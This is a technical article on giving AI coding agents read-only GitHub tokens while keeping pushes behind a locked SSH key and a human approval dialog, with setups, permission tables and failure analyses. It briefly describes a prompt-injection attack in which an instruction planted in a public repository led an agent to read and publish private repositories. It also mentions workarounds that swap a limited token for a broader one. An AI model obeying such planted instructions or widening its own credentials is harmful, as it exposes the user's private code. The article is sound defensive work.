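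Users set these constraints, along with the lifetime and confirmation options, when they add a key with `ssh-add`. 1Password has no such step, so its users have to rely on its approval settings instead.

The list of commits has to come from Git, which can work it out on the developer's machine before sending anything. Swift uses a dialog that shows the repository, branch, remote and up to five commit subjects for each updated branch, though he calls it a safety check, not a security boundary. Such a dialog makes an approval much better informed, but it is separate from the SSH signature, which would be equally valid whatever the dialog displayed.

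Commit subjects written by a coding agent are also limited evidence of what the commits change. A commit titled "Fix handling of empty queries" may also change a deployment script, by mistake or because of an injected instruction, and the title would not show it. Commit identifiers are more reliable, because Git computes each one from the commit's contents and history. A developer who has reviewed a branch can note the identifier of its last commit and check that the dialog shows the same one. If it differs, the branch has changed since the review.

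A developer can also avoid relying on the prompt for this information by reviewing the branch and then starting every push themselves, from a terminal the coding agent does not use. They then know what they are sending and when to expect a prompt, and can decline any prompt that arrives at another time.

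## How read-only tokens limit an agent

The developer decides what a read-only token permits when creating it, and the server checks every later request against that decision. The developer therefore doesn't have to trust the client to behave as expected, as a person approving an SSH login does.

### From a request to a decision

Suppose a coding agent fetches from a private repository on GitHub. Over HTTPS, Git sends the token with a request that names the repository and the operation. GitHub then has to do four things:

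1. Identify the token. Git sends a username with it, but according to GitHub's *Managing your personal access tokens*, only the token counts for the login.
2. Find the token's owner, the repositories it covers and its permissions. An expired or deleted token fails at this point.
3. Work out what the request needs. A fetch needs permission to read the repository's contents, and a push needs permission to write them.
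4. Compare the two, then serve the request or refuse it.

When an app's request to GitHub's main web API lacks a permission, GitHub returns error code 403 and a header listing the permissions the request needed. A coding agent can pass that list on to its user. The list is more helpful than ssh-agent's generic failure message.

The comparison in the fourth step follows a simple rule. A token can do what its owner can do, further limited by the permissions on the token, and it can never add to the owner's rights. For GitHub's newer "fine-grained" tokens there is one exception: they always include read access to every public repository on GitHub. In set notation, where ∩ keeps what two lists have in common and ∪ adds one list to another:

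effective access = (owner's rights ∩ token's permissions on its repositories) ∪ reading public repositories

For example, a developer might have write access to the private repositories `app` and `docs` but only read access to `billing`. They create a token that covers `docs` and `billing`, with permission to write contents. The token can write to `docs` but can only read `billing`, because the developer can't write to it. The token can't access `app` because it doesn't cover that repository. If the developer changes the permission to read-only, the token can still read `docs` and `billing` but can't write to either.

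A developer's rights can change after they create a token. If they lose access to a repository, the token stops working there. If they later gain write access to `billing`, the first version of the token can presumably write there too, even though nobody changed its settings. The read-only version stays read-only, so there is good reason to restrict the token even when its owner currently has few rights.

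A developer could also try giving the coding agent its own account and limiting that account's rights. GitHub permits such accounts for automation and calls them machine users. But according to GitHub's *Managing deploy keys*, only organizations can restrict a machine user to read-only access. Every collaborator on a personal repository has write access.

The exception for public repositories exposes no secrets, since anyone can read those repositories without a token, but it means a developer cannot use the token's repository list to control which text the coding agent reads. Strangers write much of the text in public repositories, and some of it could contain injected instructions. Limiting the agent's exposure to them requires a restriction on the network or in the harness.

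### Four credentials that can read

GitHub offers several credentials that let a program read a private repository, and they differ a lot in what else they allow.

| Credential | Reach | Expiry | Identity | Can it be read-only? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classic personal token with the `repo` scope | Every repository the user can access | None required; GitHub removes tokens unused for a year | The user | No |
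| Fine-grained personal token | Chosen repositories of one user or organization, plus reading all public ones | Chosen at creation; can be unlimited unless a policy forbids it | The user | Yes, for each permission separately |
| Read-only deploy key | One repository, through Git only | None | The repository | Yes, by default |
| GitHub App installation token | Chosen repositories where the app is installed | One hour | The app | Yes |

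Classic tokens grant permissions in a few broad bundles, which GitHub calls scopes. The `repo` scope covers both reading and writing. Avisi Apps' *Github access token scopes* describes a tool that displays code from GitHub on company wiki pages. The tool only reads code, but its makers have to request `repo` from their users because no other classic scope gives access to source code. A classic token without any scope can read only public information. Any classic token that lets a coding agent read private code therefore also lets it push.

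Fine-grained tokens removed this limitation. GitHub (2022) introduced them with more than 50 permissions, each of which the user could set to no access, read, or read and write. A token could, for instance, read issues and do nothing else. For the two-credential design, the useful permissions are read access to Contents (files, commits and branches), Issues and Pull requests. GitHub adds read access to Metadata (basic information about the repository).

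Fine-grained tokens have limitations that can lead a developer to use a classic token instead. Each one covers a single user's or organization's repositories, so a developer who works for two organizations needs two tokens. An organization may require an administrator to approve the token, and until then it can read only public material. Outside collaborators, who have access to particular repositories of an organization but don't belong to it, can't use a fine-grained token for those repositories. Fine-grained tokens also can't call GitHub's Checks API, through which many automated tests report their results, so a coding agent may be unable to see why a test failed.

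A read-only deploy key would suit the outside collaborator if an administrator of the repository agrees to add it. All deploy keys used to allow both reading and writing. GitHub's *Read-only deploy keys* announced that new keys created on the website would be read-only by default, with a box to tick for write access. Ticking the box lets the key perform the same actions as an organization member with administrator rights.

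Deploy keys are less convenient for a coding agent than for the servers they were designed for. GitHub accepts each key for only one repository. A deploy key also cannot read issues or pull requests, since those go through the web API. Because it is an SSH key, the developer's machine has two kinds of SSH key for the same server, one for reading and one for pushing, and the SSH configuration has to select the right one for each address. A deploy key belongs to the repository, so it keeps working after its creator leaves the project, until someone remembers to delete it.

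Installation tokens come from GitHub Apps, which are registered programs with their own permissions that a user or organization installs on chosen repositories. An app proves its identity with a private key and receives a token that lasts one hour, so a copied token stops working within the hour. The app can also request a token with fewer permissions than it holds. However, anyone who has the private key can create new tokens. If the coding agent can read this key, the short lifetime protects very little, and the agent can get any permission the app has. The key belongs on a machine or in a service that the coding agent can't reach.

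An installation token isn't tied to a user, so only the app's permissions determine whether a request succeeds. A coding agent with such a token might read repositories that the developer instructing it cannot open, and then describe their contents to that developer. An organization that installs one app for everybody should account for this when choosing which repositories the app can access, or issue a narrower token for each session.

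For a single developer at their own computer, a fine-grained token is usually the best of the four. It takes a few minutes to create, works for both Git and the web API, and can cover several repositories. Installation tokens are worth the extra setup when a company runs many coding agents and can keep the app's key elsewhere.

### The permission each operation needs

The table assumes a private repository on GitHub and a fine-grained token with the read-only set described above.

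| Operation | Fine-grained permission | Classic scope | Does the read-only token allow it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clone or fetch | Contents: read | `repo` | Yes |
| Read an issue | Issues: read | `repo` | Yes |
| Push a branch | Contents: write | `repo` | No |
| Open a pull request | Pull requests: write | `repo` | No |
| Publish a change to a workflow file | Contents: write and Workflows: write | `repo` and `workflow` | No |

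A single classic scope covers the first four rows, from cloning to opening a pull request. With fine-grained permissions, a developer can also allow some kinds of writes but not others. For example, a coding agent with write access to Pull requests and read access to Contents could edit a pull request's description but not push code to its branch.

A token with permission to open pull requests may still be unable to open one. According to GitHub's *REST API endpoints for pull requests*, opening one in a public repository also requires the user to have write access to one of the branches involved and, if an organization owns the repository, to be a member of that organization. These conditions depend on the token owner's account, so the token cannot supply them.

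Workflow files, kept in the repository's `.github/workflows` folder, are instructions for GitHub Actions, the service that runs tests and other jobs on GitHub's machines. Editing one can change what GitHub runs automatically, perhaps with access to passwords stored on GitHub, so GitHub requires a separate permission to edit these files. Classic tokens likewise need the `workflow` scope in addition to `repo`.

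This extra check applies to tokens but not to SSH keys on user accounts, so when a developer unlocks the key for a push, any changes to workflow files are pushed too. A developer reviewing a coding agent's branch should look at the workflow folder first.

GitLab now has a similar system. Its older scopes, such as `api` and `read_api`, apply to every project the user can reach, so even the read-only `read_api` is too broad. GitLab's *Limit credential exposure with fine-grained personal access tokens* says that fine-grained tokens became generally available in version 19.2. The user selects projects or groups and then assigns permissions for each type of resource. Cloning requires the Download permission on the Code resource, and pushing requires Push, according to GitLab's *Fine-grained permissions for Git and other operations*. A token with only Download is equivalent to one with GitHub's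 `Contents: read`.

GitLab also combines rights much as GitHub does. GitLab's *Granular Access* describes how it checks that the token's permissions include the requested resource within the group or project the token covers. For tokens attached to a project, GitLab combines the token's scopes with an assigned role. Expiry is stricter than on GitHub. GitLab's *Fine-grained personal access tokens* explains that a fine-grained token lasts 365 days unless the user picks another date, and that 365 days is also the default maximum. Tokens of the older kind keep working unless an administrator sets a date after which everyone must use the new kind, so a developer who creates a narrow token still has to delete the broad one.

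### Why a refusal by the server is stronger than a rule

A line in the prompt such as "you have read-only access" works only if the model follows it. A rule in the harness's settings is better because ordinary code enforces it. But that code usually runs on the same machine as the coding agent, where a mistaken edit to a settings file might remove the rule. The code also has to allow or block a command before it runs, so a rule against `git push` can miss a push made by a tool or script that isn't on its list.

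GitHub rejects a write request when the token permits only reading. It does so whether the request came from a misunderstanding, an injected instruction or a bug in a script.

Ellipsis, a company that runs coding agents in the cloud, relies on GitHub to enforce the permissions on its agents' tokens. Ellipsis' *Permissions* describes an agent that rewrites pull request descriptions using a token that can write to pull requests but only read repository contents. If anything in the agent's sandbox attempts a push, GitHub refuses with a 403. Ellipsis' `read_only` setting creates a token that can read contents, issues, metadata and pull requests but write nothing. These are a vendor's descriptions of its own product, but GitHub issues the refusal, and anyone can check it by trying to push with such a token.

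Some Cursor users ran into the same kind of refusal by accident. In *Pull request create failed*, a thread on Cursor's forum, a cloud coding agent pushed its branch, but GitHub would not let it open a pull request. According to a reply, this is a known issue in which the sandbox's installation token lacks write access to pull requests even when the app's permissions are set correctly. Another user, in *Failed to Create a GitHub Pull Request from Cursor Web*, got the same error although the settings page listed read and write access to pull requests. GitHub refused because the token lacked write access, even though the user had asked for the pull request and Cursor's app had permission to open it.

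This fault was frustrating, but it is good evidence that the limit does not depend on what the coding agent or its user wants. It also shows that a settings page can be wrong about a token's permissions. Here the token could do less than the page indicated, which caused only inconvenience, but a developer who relies on a token being read-only should test the token itself.

*Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* uses the same division in its threat model, which trusts the server to enforce permissions and treats the model and everything it reads as potentially hostile. The paper describes a reported attack in which an instruction planted in a public repository led an AI agent to read its user's private repositories and publish what it found. The paper argues that a fine-grained token with read access to a single repository would have prevented this.

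That token would have kept the agent out of the other private repositories and stopped it from publishing through GitHub. A read-only token for all of the user's repositories would have prevented only the publishing, and a coding agent that can read private code may still disclose it through another channel. Limiting which repositories a token can access is therefore worthwhile even when the token is read-only.

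The server blocks writes only for requests that use the read-only token, so the developer still has to remove from the machine any other credential that allows writes.

A fixed token also grants the same access for every task. In the paper's example, a user first asks for a summary of open issues, which needs only read access, and then for a fix for a failing build, which eventually requires a push. A developer who has to replace the token for every second task will be tempted to create one that covers every task. The two-credential design avoids this by leaving the token unchanged and routing the write through a person. Some platforms instead keep the agent read-only and have a separate job check and carry out its writes.

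### How people scope tokens in practice

GitHub has offered narrow tokens since 2022, but many of the credentials people give AI coding tools are broad. In September 2026, the security vendor Hush Security published a study of about 82,000 configuration files from public GitHub repositories. The files configure connections through MCP (Model Context Protocol), a standard way for AI agents to use outside tools and services. Help Net Security's *Hardcoded MCP credentials found in public GitHub files* summarises the study.

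Hush found an actual credential written into 12 percent of the places where one could go. Of the credentials whose scope it could classify, 53 percent reached a whole organization, account, workspace or database. Of the credentials with a defined expiry policy, 80 percent did not expire by default. Of all the credentials written into the files, 24 percent were types designed to be both broad and non-expiring.

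These numbers describe how each type of credential usually behaves more than the state of each individual one. Hush did not try to log in with the credentials it found, so some may no longer work. Fifty-five percent had no format that could be traced to a particular vendor, which probably kept many of them out of the classified group. Because the sample also includes database passwords and keys for many services, and comes only from people who had made their configuration public, it cannot show how many coding agents hold a GitHub token that can push. It does support the conclusion that a developer who accepts the default type of credential will often get one that is broad and long-lived.

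An earlier vendor study points in the same direction. Astrix examined more than 5,200 public repositories of MCP servers, the programs at the other end of these connections, in 2025. It reported that 53 percent relied on static keys or personal access tokens, and only 8.5 percent used OAuth, a standard for delegating limited access. (This 53 percent measures the kind of credential, not its scope, and its match with Hush's figure is a coincidence.)

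Excess permission also occurs outside AI tools. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* cites a study of 447,000 GitHub workflows in which 99.8 percent had more privilege than they needed.

Hush also checked the history of 7,681 configurations that contained credentials. In 243 of them, about 3 percent, someone had removed a secret from the current file but left it in an earlier commit. A coding agent whose token gives it read access to a repository's contents can read that history too. If the deleted secret was a token with write access, the agent's clone contains a credential that may still allow pushes. Deleting the line doesn't invalidate the credential, so the owner has to revoke it where it was issued.

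Some users give an agent a broad token because setup instructions recommend it. Nous Research's *Github Auth* is a skill that comes installed with Hermes Agent, an open-source AI agent, which loads it when a user asks for help with GitHub. Its recommended method uses a classic token with the `repo` and `workflow` scopes, and a scope for reading organization data if needed. The skill sensibly suggests a 90-day expiry, but by default it has Git store the token unencrypted in a file.

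As an alternative, the skill creates an SSH key with an empty passphrase, so the key works without a person unlocking it. The skill also configures Git to replace GitHub's HTTPS addresses with SSH ones. In a two-credential setup, this would make fetches use the key meant for pushes instead of the read-only token. A developer who has followed such instructions should check Git's global configuration for that replacement before relying on this setup.

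If GitHub denies permission, the skill's troubleshooting advice suggests that the token may lack the `repo` scope and recommends generating a new one with the correct scopes. In a read-only setup the denial is intentional, and a developer who follows the advice in a hurry replaces the read-only token with one that can push. No server check can prevent this, because the owner is entitled to create the broader token. A note in the project's instruction file that the coding agent's token is read-only on purpose helps.

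The skill's choice is understandable, since it allows one token to work for every task, including pushes and pull requests. But even a coding agent that pushes doesn't need so much access. JodApp's *GitHub Personal Access Token Setup*, written for Claude Code, recommends a fine-grained token for selected repositories, also with a 90-day expiry. The token has write access to Contents, Issues and Pull requests, and no access to nearly everything else.

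That token would do much less damage than the classic one if it leaked, but it can still push without anyone's approval. To fit it into the two-credential design, a developer would keep JodApp's list of repositories and lower those three permissions to read. Ellipsis' default tokens need a similar change. They last an hour and cover only the sandbox's repositories, but they carry all of the app's permissions there unless the user narrows them.

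## A working setup with open reads and approved pushes

A read-only token and a locked SSH key work together only if Git uses the token for every fetch and the key for every push. Git can do this by rewriting the repository's address. Before coding agents were common, developers already used this feature to keep fingerprint prompts meaningful.

### Batchelder's address rules

Ned Batchelder maintains coverage.py, a tool that measures how much of a Python program its tests run. People who report bugs sometimes ask him to clone a whole project and run its test suite, and he can't review all the code first. His terminal sessions could push to GitHub without a password, and Batchelder (2022), in *Secure maintainer workflow*, worried that such code could misuse the credentials in them. A coding agent raises much the same problem, because it also runs commands that the user hasn't checked.

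A month later he was using 1Password as his ssh-agent, with a fingerprint for authorization. As Batchelder (2022) explains in *Secure maintainer workflow, continued*, this had a drawback. A repository with an SSH address needs a key even for a pull, and even if it is public. He didn't want to touch the sensor just to read public information, because he might stop noticing when a touch mattered. So he made Git pull over HTTPS and push over SSH, with four lines in its configuration file:

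```
[url "git@github.com:"]
    pushInsteadOf = git@github.com:
[url "https://github.com/"]
    insteadOf = git@github.com:
```

Batchelder finds this syntax backwards, and most people probably would too. The text in quotation marks is the new beginning of the address, and the line below gives the old beginning that Git looks for.

1. The first line starts a group of rules that produce SSH addresses.
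2. The second line applies only to pushes. It replaces the SSH address with itself, which looks pointless but keeps pushes on SSH. The documentation of grit, a reimplementation of Git, explains that a push prefers `pushInsteadOf` rules and falls back to `insteadOf` rules. Without this line, the fourth line would therefore send pushes over HTTPS too.
3. The third line starts a group of rules that produce HTTPS addresses.
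4. The fourth line replaces the SSH address with the HTTPS one. Fetches use only this kind of rule.

If a repository's remote is `git@github.com:ann/app.git`, Git fetches from `https://github.com/ann/app.git` and pushes to the original address.

The four lines don't affect a repository cloned with an HTTPS address, so Git would both fetch and push over HTTPS. To send those pushes over SSH as well, the developer can add `pushInsteadOf = https://github.com/` below the second line. Two of Batchelder's readers describe similar rules in comments. One pushes with a YubiKey that needs a PIN and a touch each time, and fetches over HTTPS "in order not to drive myself crazy".

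An explicit push address on a remote can break this setup. According to Git's manual, Git ignores `pushInsteadOf` for any remote that has one. The `insteadOf` rule presumably still applies, so the push would go over HTTPS and fail with a read-only token. Batchelder notes that `git remote -v` shows the addresses after rewriting. A developer can run it in each repository before starting a coding agent, and check that the fetch address begins with `https://` and the push address with `git@`.

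### Private repositories

Reading a public repository over HTTPS requires no credential, but reading a private one does, so Batchelder went back to SSH for private repositories. He invented an address prefix, `github_private:`, and added a rule that turns it into the SSH address for both fetches and pushes. He then wrote a Git command that checks whether a repository is private and, if it is, changes its remotes to use the prefix. He called this arrangement "baroque" and a work in progress.

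It also required his fingerprint to fetch from private repositories, so a coding agent couldn't fetch from them while its user was away.

A read-only token makes the workaround unnecessary. GitHub had introduced fine-grained tokens two months before Batchelder's post, and they work for Git over HTTPS. With a token that can read repository contents, Git can fetch private repositories the same way as public ones, so the original four lines cover both. GitHub's documentation has a link that opens the token form with only that permission selected. A token created from that link lasts 30 days by default, so if fetches start failing after a month, the token has probably expired.

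If the token can also read issues and pull requests, Git and gh can share it. Running `gh auth setup-git` makes Git get its HTTPS credential from gh, so the developer maintains only one token.

Outside collaborators who fetch with read-only deploy keys need a separate key for each repository. *Multiple Deploy-Key Repos* (jefftk, 2022) gives each key an alias in the SSH configuration, such as `github-repo1`, and ssh uses the matching key when an address begins with that alias. The second example in the post names the first repository's key file, apparently by mistake. To keep pushes on the locked key, the developer would also need a `pushInsteadOf` line for each alias.

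### Swift's version for coding agents

Ryan Swift's setup uses the same split between HTTPS and SSH, but he built it because of coding agents. He had been trusting them as much as he trusted himself. After they opened the pull requests that embarrassed him, he wanted to avoid a bad reputation and stop bothering maintainers. He added a dedicated SSH key, a read-only token for gh and a dialog that summarizes each push.

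The key has a passphrase, and Swift keeps it out of ssh-agent with the setting `IdentityAgent none`. An SSH configuration for this could look as follows:

```
Host github.com
    IdentityFile ~/.ssh/github_push
    IdentitiesOnly yes
    IdentityAgent none
```

`IdentityFile` sets the key's path, and `IdentitiesOnly` stops ssh from offering keys that the configuration doesn't list. `IdentityAgent none` stops ssh from using any ssh-agent for GitHub. According to Linux Audit's *SSH IdentityAgent option*, this setting overrides `SSH_AUTH_SOCK`, the variable that normally gives a coding agent access to ssh-agent. Every push therefore needs the passphrase, which Swift calls "intentionally inconvenient".

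These lines only control ssh connections to GitHub and don't remove a key already in ssh-agent, so the developer should never load the push key with `ssh-add`. Someone who prefers a fingerprint to a passphrase can point `IdentityAgent` at 1Password's socket instead, and set 1Password to require approval for each request.

With the read-only token, Swift's coding agents can check the status of pull requests but can't create them. He finds this the most inconvenient part of his setup. He would like the agents to read issues, checks and reviews freely but need his confirmation for any write. A proxy that holds the credential might make this possible.

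The dialog comes from a pre-push hook, a script that Git runs during a push. According to Git's manual, the hook receives the name and address of the remote, plus one line for each branch or tag in the push, with its commit identifiers on the developer's machine and on the server. If the script exits with an error, Git stops without pushing anything.

Swift's script turns these lines into a summary of which branches the push would create, update or delete, then prompts the user to allow or cancel the push. On a desktop, the user clicks a button. Without a graphical session, the user has to type "push" in the terminal. If there is no terminal either, the script blocks the push.

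For an existing branch, the script lists up to five commits that the server's copy of the branch lacks, but for a new branch it lists the latest five commits whether or not the server already has them. If a coding agent creates a branch with two new commits, the dialog also shows three old ones without distinguishing them. This will happen often with agents that start a new branch for each task. The script also prints only the subject line of each commit. Changing `%s` to `%h %s` in its two `git log` commands would add the short commit identifier, which the developer can compare with the commit they reviewed.

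The passphrase prompt comes before the dialog. DevTut's *Git Client-Side Hooks* explains that Git runs this hook after checking the state of the remote but before pushing anything. Git has to log in to make that check, so the developer unlocks the key before seeing the summary. They can still cancel at the dialog, and no commits leave the machine until they accept it. But the opposite order would be better, because people who have just typed a passphrase may be inclined to click through the dialog.

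Swift sets `core.hooksPath` globally so that the script runs in every repository. Git then looks for all hooks in the folder named by that setting, so a project's own hooks, such as a check before each commit, stop running unless the developer copies them there. A repository can also have its own `core.hooksPath`, which overrides the global one, and some development tools set it automatically. The dialog would not appear in such a repository. Running `git config --show-origin core.hooksPath` there shows which setting applies.

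Swift writes that the dialog "is not a security boundary", because any program running under his account can skip the hook or change his Git configuration. He treats it as a safety check against accidental or low-effort pushes, and relies on GitHub's permissions and branch protection for anything important. The passphrase is a much stronger control than the dialog, since a program can't decrypt the key without it.

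### Four commands through the combined setup

Suppose a coding agent is working in the private repository `ann/app` while the developer is out. The machine has Batchelder's address rules, a read-only token that Git and gh share, and Swift's locked key and dialog.

| Command | Credential tried | Who refuses | What the coding agent sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| `git fetch` | Read-only token over HTTPS | Nobody | The normal output of a fetch |
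| `git commit` | None | Nobody | The new commit's short identifier |
| `git push` | Locked SSH key | ssh can't unlock the key, so GitHub rejects the login | A "permission denied" error, or no response until the command times out |
| `gh pr create` | Read-only token through the web API | GitHub | "Resource not accessible by personal access token" |

The commit succeeds because Git does not contact the server. If the developer has turned on commit signing, however, Git also needs a signing key, and the commit fails if nobody is there to unlock it. To get signed commits from an unattended agent, the developer has to give it a signing key that it can use without someone unlocking it.

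The result of the push depends on how the harness runs commands. If ssh can open a passphrase prompt, the command hangs until somebody returns to answer it or the harness stops the command. If ssh can't open a prompt, it skips the key, and GitHub refuses the login. In both cases the branch stays on the developer's disk, and the developer can push it later.

The dialog does not appear during this failed push because Git runs the hook only after a successful login. If a coding agent reports the script's message "Push blocked: No human confirmation available" while nobody is at the computer, Git must have logged in without a person, and the developer should look for an unlocked key or a writable token.

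GitHub checks the token for `gh pr create` and refuses the request, though gh may stop earlier if the branch is not on the server yet. In *Failed to Create a GitHub Pull Request from Cursor Web*, the error ended with `createPullRequest`, the name of the refused operation. The name helps identify the problem because a missing read permission can produce nearly the same message. A user who replied to flyx's *Cannot do gh pr view with fine-grained access token* got such an error while viewing a pull request, with a token that could write to pull requests. That error named `statusCheckRollup`, the combined result of a commit's automated tests. In such a case, adding read access to commit statuses may help, without granting any write access.

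The server also does not refuse every write. Users report in *Fine-grained PAT with "read-only" Issues permissions can still create issues* that these tokens can open issues in public repositories.

### Finding the other credentials

The approval gate works only if the coding agent has no other credential with write access. A developer who has just set up the locked key usually still has several such credentials from before, and the most common is probably gh's login. GitHub's *gh-auth-login* lists `repo`, which includes write access, among the minimum scopes for a classic token. gh keeps its token in the system's credential store or, if that fails, in a plain text file.

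GitHub's *gh environment* explains that the variables GH_TOKEN and GITHUB_TOKEN take precedence over stored credentials, so setting GH_TOKEN to the read-only token makes gh use that token but leaves the old login on the machine. The developer should therefore also log out of gh and revoke the old token on GitHub.

The variables can also hold the wrong token. In *Pull request create failed*, a user of Cursor's cloud coding agent worked around a fault by creating a token with access to issues and pull requests and saving it as GH_TOKEN. gh then used that token instead of the limited one Cursor had issued. A developer who forgets about such a fix leaves the coding agent with write access for as long as the token lasts.

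Other developer tools may keep their own tokens. For example, mise, a program that installs programming tools, can use a plain text file of GitHub tokens. Its documentation page *github tokens* lists, as one use for this file, giving mise a broader token when the gh token has a restricted scope. A developer who narrowed the gh token might therefore still have a broader one in a file that the coding agent can read.

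| What to check | How to check it | What to change |
|---|---|---|
| Passwords and tokens stored for Git | Search for github.com in the system's credential store, `~/.git-credentials` and `~/.netrc` | Replace them with the read-only token |
| gh's stored login | Run `gh auth status` | Log out and revoke the token |
| Environment variables | Look for GH_TOKEN and GITHUB_TOKEN where the coding agent starts | Keep only the read-only token |
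| Tokens of other tools | Look through their configuration files | Use the read-only token or none |
| Other loaded keys | Run `ssh-add -l` | Remove them, or give the coding agent a separate ssh-agent |
| Key files without a passphrase | Look in `~/.ssh` | Add a passphrase with `ssh-keygen -p`, or delete the key |
| A forwarded ssh-agent | Run `ssh-add -l` on the remote machine and look for `ForwardAgent` in the SSH configuration | Turn forwarding off |
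| An editor's credential helper | Check the editor's Git settings, including those for remote sessions | Turn it off where the coding agent runs |

A search of the machine may miss some credentials, so the developer should also check the settings on GitHub. The account settings list SSH keys, personal access tokens and authorized applications, and each repository's settings list its deploy keys. Removing every entry that has write access and no current use disables those credentials wherever copies are stored. The developer should separately check whether the coding agent can control a browser that is logged in to GitHub, because the agent could then act through the website without a token or key.

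Running `git push --dry-run` tests the setup by contacting the server as a real push would, without changing anything there. If it succeeds without anyone unlocking a key, Git has logged in with a credential that doesn't need a person, such as a stored token with write access. The coding agent should run the test, because its environment can differ from the developer's terminal.

Ericksen's *gh auth guide* pairs a fingerprint-protected SSH key for Git with a fine-grained token for gh, mainly to protect against malicious packages. The installation script in such a package can search environment variables, home folders and the system keychain for tokens and SSH keys. Coding agents install packages too, so removing unneeded credentials protects against those scripts even if the agent makes no mistakes.

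### Lee's sandbox and separate ssh-agent

*Sandboxing coding agents* describes Micah Lee's August 2026 design, which lets a coding agent push without approval, but only to one repository. Each agent runs in Docker Sandboxes, a product that isolates it from the rest of the computer, and works in its own clone of the project so that two agents running at once don't overwrite each other's files.

Docker Sandboxes can forward the developer's ssh-agent into a sandbox so that the coding agent can sign commits. To avoid forwarding his normal one, Lee sets up a separate ssh-agent in four steps:

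1. He creates an SSH key for the coding agent and registers it on GitHub as a signing key only, so it can't log in.
2. A script starts a separate ssh-agent and loads only this key. Lee types its passphrase once.
3. The script restarts the sandbox service so that it forwards the separate ssh-agent. Another command stops this ssh-agent later and restores the usual one.
4. Inside the sandbox, he runs `ssh-add -L` to check that the signing key is the only one available.

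The coding agent can then sign any number of commits without Lee's involvement. The commits carry the name "Micah Lee (agent)" because he thinks people should be open about their use of AI. His key for logging in to GitHub is on a YubiKey and is not in the separate ssh-agent.

For everything else, the coding agent has a fine-grained token for one repository. The token grants write access to contents, issues and pull requests, and read access to commit statuses and GitHub Actions results. Lee attaches the token to each sandbox individually. He warns against the global setting that Docker's documentation recommends, because it would give every sandbox access to his whole GitHub account.

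Lee tested the setup by asking Claude to add something clever to the README file, commit it on a new branch and open a pull request. Claude did so in 30 seconds without asking for permission, and Lee reviewed and merged the result. This shows that the setup works when the coding agent cooperates, but it doesn't test the limits on the agent's access. Testing those would require checking, for example, that the sandbox can't read another of his private repositories. Running `gh auth status` isn't enough to check this, because its output in Lee's example shows the account but not the repositories that the token covers.

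Lee reviews the work before merging it, but his token alone doesn't enforce that review. Write access to contents includes the main branch unless branch protection blocks it. GitHub's link for creating a token that can update code and open pull requests has the description "Write code and push it to main!" In Lee's test, the coding agent used a separate branch because he had asked it to. Anyone who copies this design should also protect the main branch.

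Lee's design is more convenient for long unattended jobs. He suggests running the coding agents on a server and returning later to review their pull requests. Its main protection is that an unwanted push can affect only one repository. With Swift's design, an unwanted push can happen only after a person makes a mistake, but the key can reach every repository the account can write to. I would choose Lee's design for a repository where a bad branch does no harm, and Swift's where any push could start a deployment or become public immediately.

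A developer can also combine the two by keeping Lee's sandbox and changing the token's three write permissions to read. The coding agent then fetches and signs commits in the sandbox, and the developer pushes from outside it with the locked key. The developer should fetch the finished branch into a separate clone and push from there, because the agent can change the Git settings and hooks in its own folder.

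Some developers give the coding agent its own identity without a sandbox. In *agent identity git commits*, Poehnelt uses a rules file that instructs the agent to commit under a bot's name and push with the bot's key. This makes the agent's commits easy to attribute, but only if the agent follows the file, and the agent still has access to the developer's own credentials. Poehnelt calls a fully sandboxed environment with no real credentials the "proper" approach.

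### Everyday keys and hardware-protected keys

The two-credential design requires a person to approve every push. Some developers instead require approval only for operations where a mistake would be hardest to repair. In *Hot Keys and Hardware Keys for Agentic Workflows*, ncrmro recommends an everyday key that stays unlocked in ssh-agent for routine pushes and development servers, and a second key on a YubiKey that needs a PIN and a touch. The second key is for logging in to production servers, re-encrypting stored secrets and force-pushing to important branches, which overwrites their history. The everyday key is enough if an accident would take an hour to fix, but an operation should require the hardware key if an accident could take a weekend to fix.

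ncrmro leaves the coding agent's share of the everyday access to the reader. It can have the everyday key, a token for particular repositories, or no credential at all. With the everyday key, ncrmro expects the damage from a mistake to stay at the level of a branch.

This expectation is too optimistic for GitHub, which gives every authentication key on an account the same rights. ncrmro's configuration uses a special Git command to send force pushes through the hardware key, but GitHub would accept the same force push with the everyday key unless branch protection stopped it. A production server can be configured to accept only the hardware key, so the division protects production servers much better than it protects branches.

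For organizations that use single sign-on, a central login for all of a company's services, GitHub requires each SSH key to be authorized separately. If a developer authorizes only the hardware key, GitHub will reject the everyday key for all of that organization's repositories.

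## What damage remains possible when the gate fails

Either credential in the two-credential design can fail, and the damage depends on which one does. In the earlier example, the developer can write to `app` and `docs` but only read `billing`, and the coding agent has a read-only token for `docs` and `billing`. If the agent tries to change `docs` with that token, GitHub refuses, even if the SSH key is unlocked. If the agent pushes over SSH while the key is unlocked, GitHub accepts changes to `app` and `docs`. The token's scope doesn't limit these pushes because Git doesn't send the token over SSH.

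The token in this example doesn't give the coding agent access to `app`, but with an unlocked key the agent can fetch from `app` as well as push to it. Batchelder's address rules send fetches over HTTPS only by default, so the agent can still fetch over SSH. Every unlock may therefore give the agent access to a repository that the developer left off the token to keep private.

The type of key determines how much an unlock puts at risk. An account key can change every repository the person can write to, a deploy key with write access can change only one, and a read-only deploy key can't change any. If a developer's coding agents all work in one repository, a passphrase-protected deploy key is a reasonable choice for pushing, because a careless unlock can't affect any other project. But the key may have more rights within that repository than the developer's own account.

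### Failures, harms and repairs

The table assumes that the SSH key belongs to a user account and that the forgotten token has the broad `repo` scope that gh's usual login grants. A leaked token is one that an outsider has copied. In the last row, included for comparison, both credentials work as intended, but a mistake or a prompt injection has misled the coding agent.

| Failure | Changed code | Disclosed code | Credentials found in the code |
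|---|---|---|---|
| Careless unlock for a single login | Normally one push, which can change many branches of one repository | One repository, if the login goes to a fetch instead | Those in that repository and its history |
| Approval window left open | Every repository the account can write to, until the window closes | Every repository the account can read | Those in all of these repositories |
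| Forgotten write token | Every repository the account can write to, at any time | Every repository the account can read, and the token can also publish copies | Those in all of these repositories |
| Leaked read-only token | None directly | Every repository the token covers | Those in the covered repositories |
| No failure, but a misled coding agent | None directly | Every repository the token covers, if the coding agent has a way to send it out | Those in the covered repositories |

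The forgotten write token is the worst of these failures. It works without a prompt that the developer could decline, and it may not expire. It also works through the web API, so a coding agent can use it to create repositories, publish releases and post comments, none of which an SSH key allows on GitHub.

| Failure | Likely first sign | How to stop it | What to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careless unlock | An unfamiliar push in the repository's activity list | The next login needs a new approval anyway | Revert the commits or restore the branch |
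| Approval window left open | Several unfamiliar pushes, perhaps in different repositories | Remove the key from ssh-agent, or its public key from the GitHub account | The same, in every affected repository |
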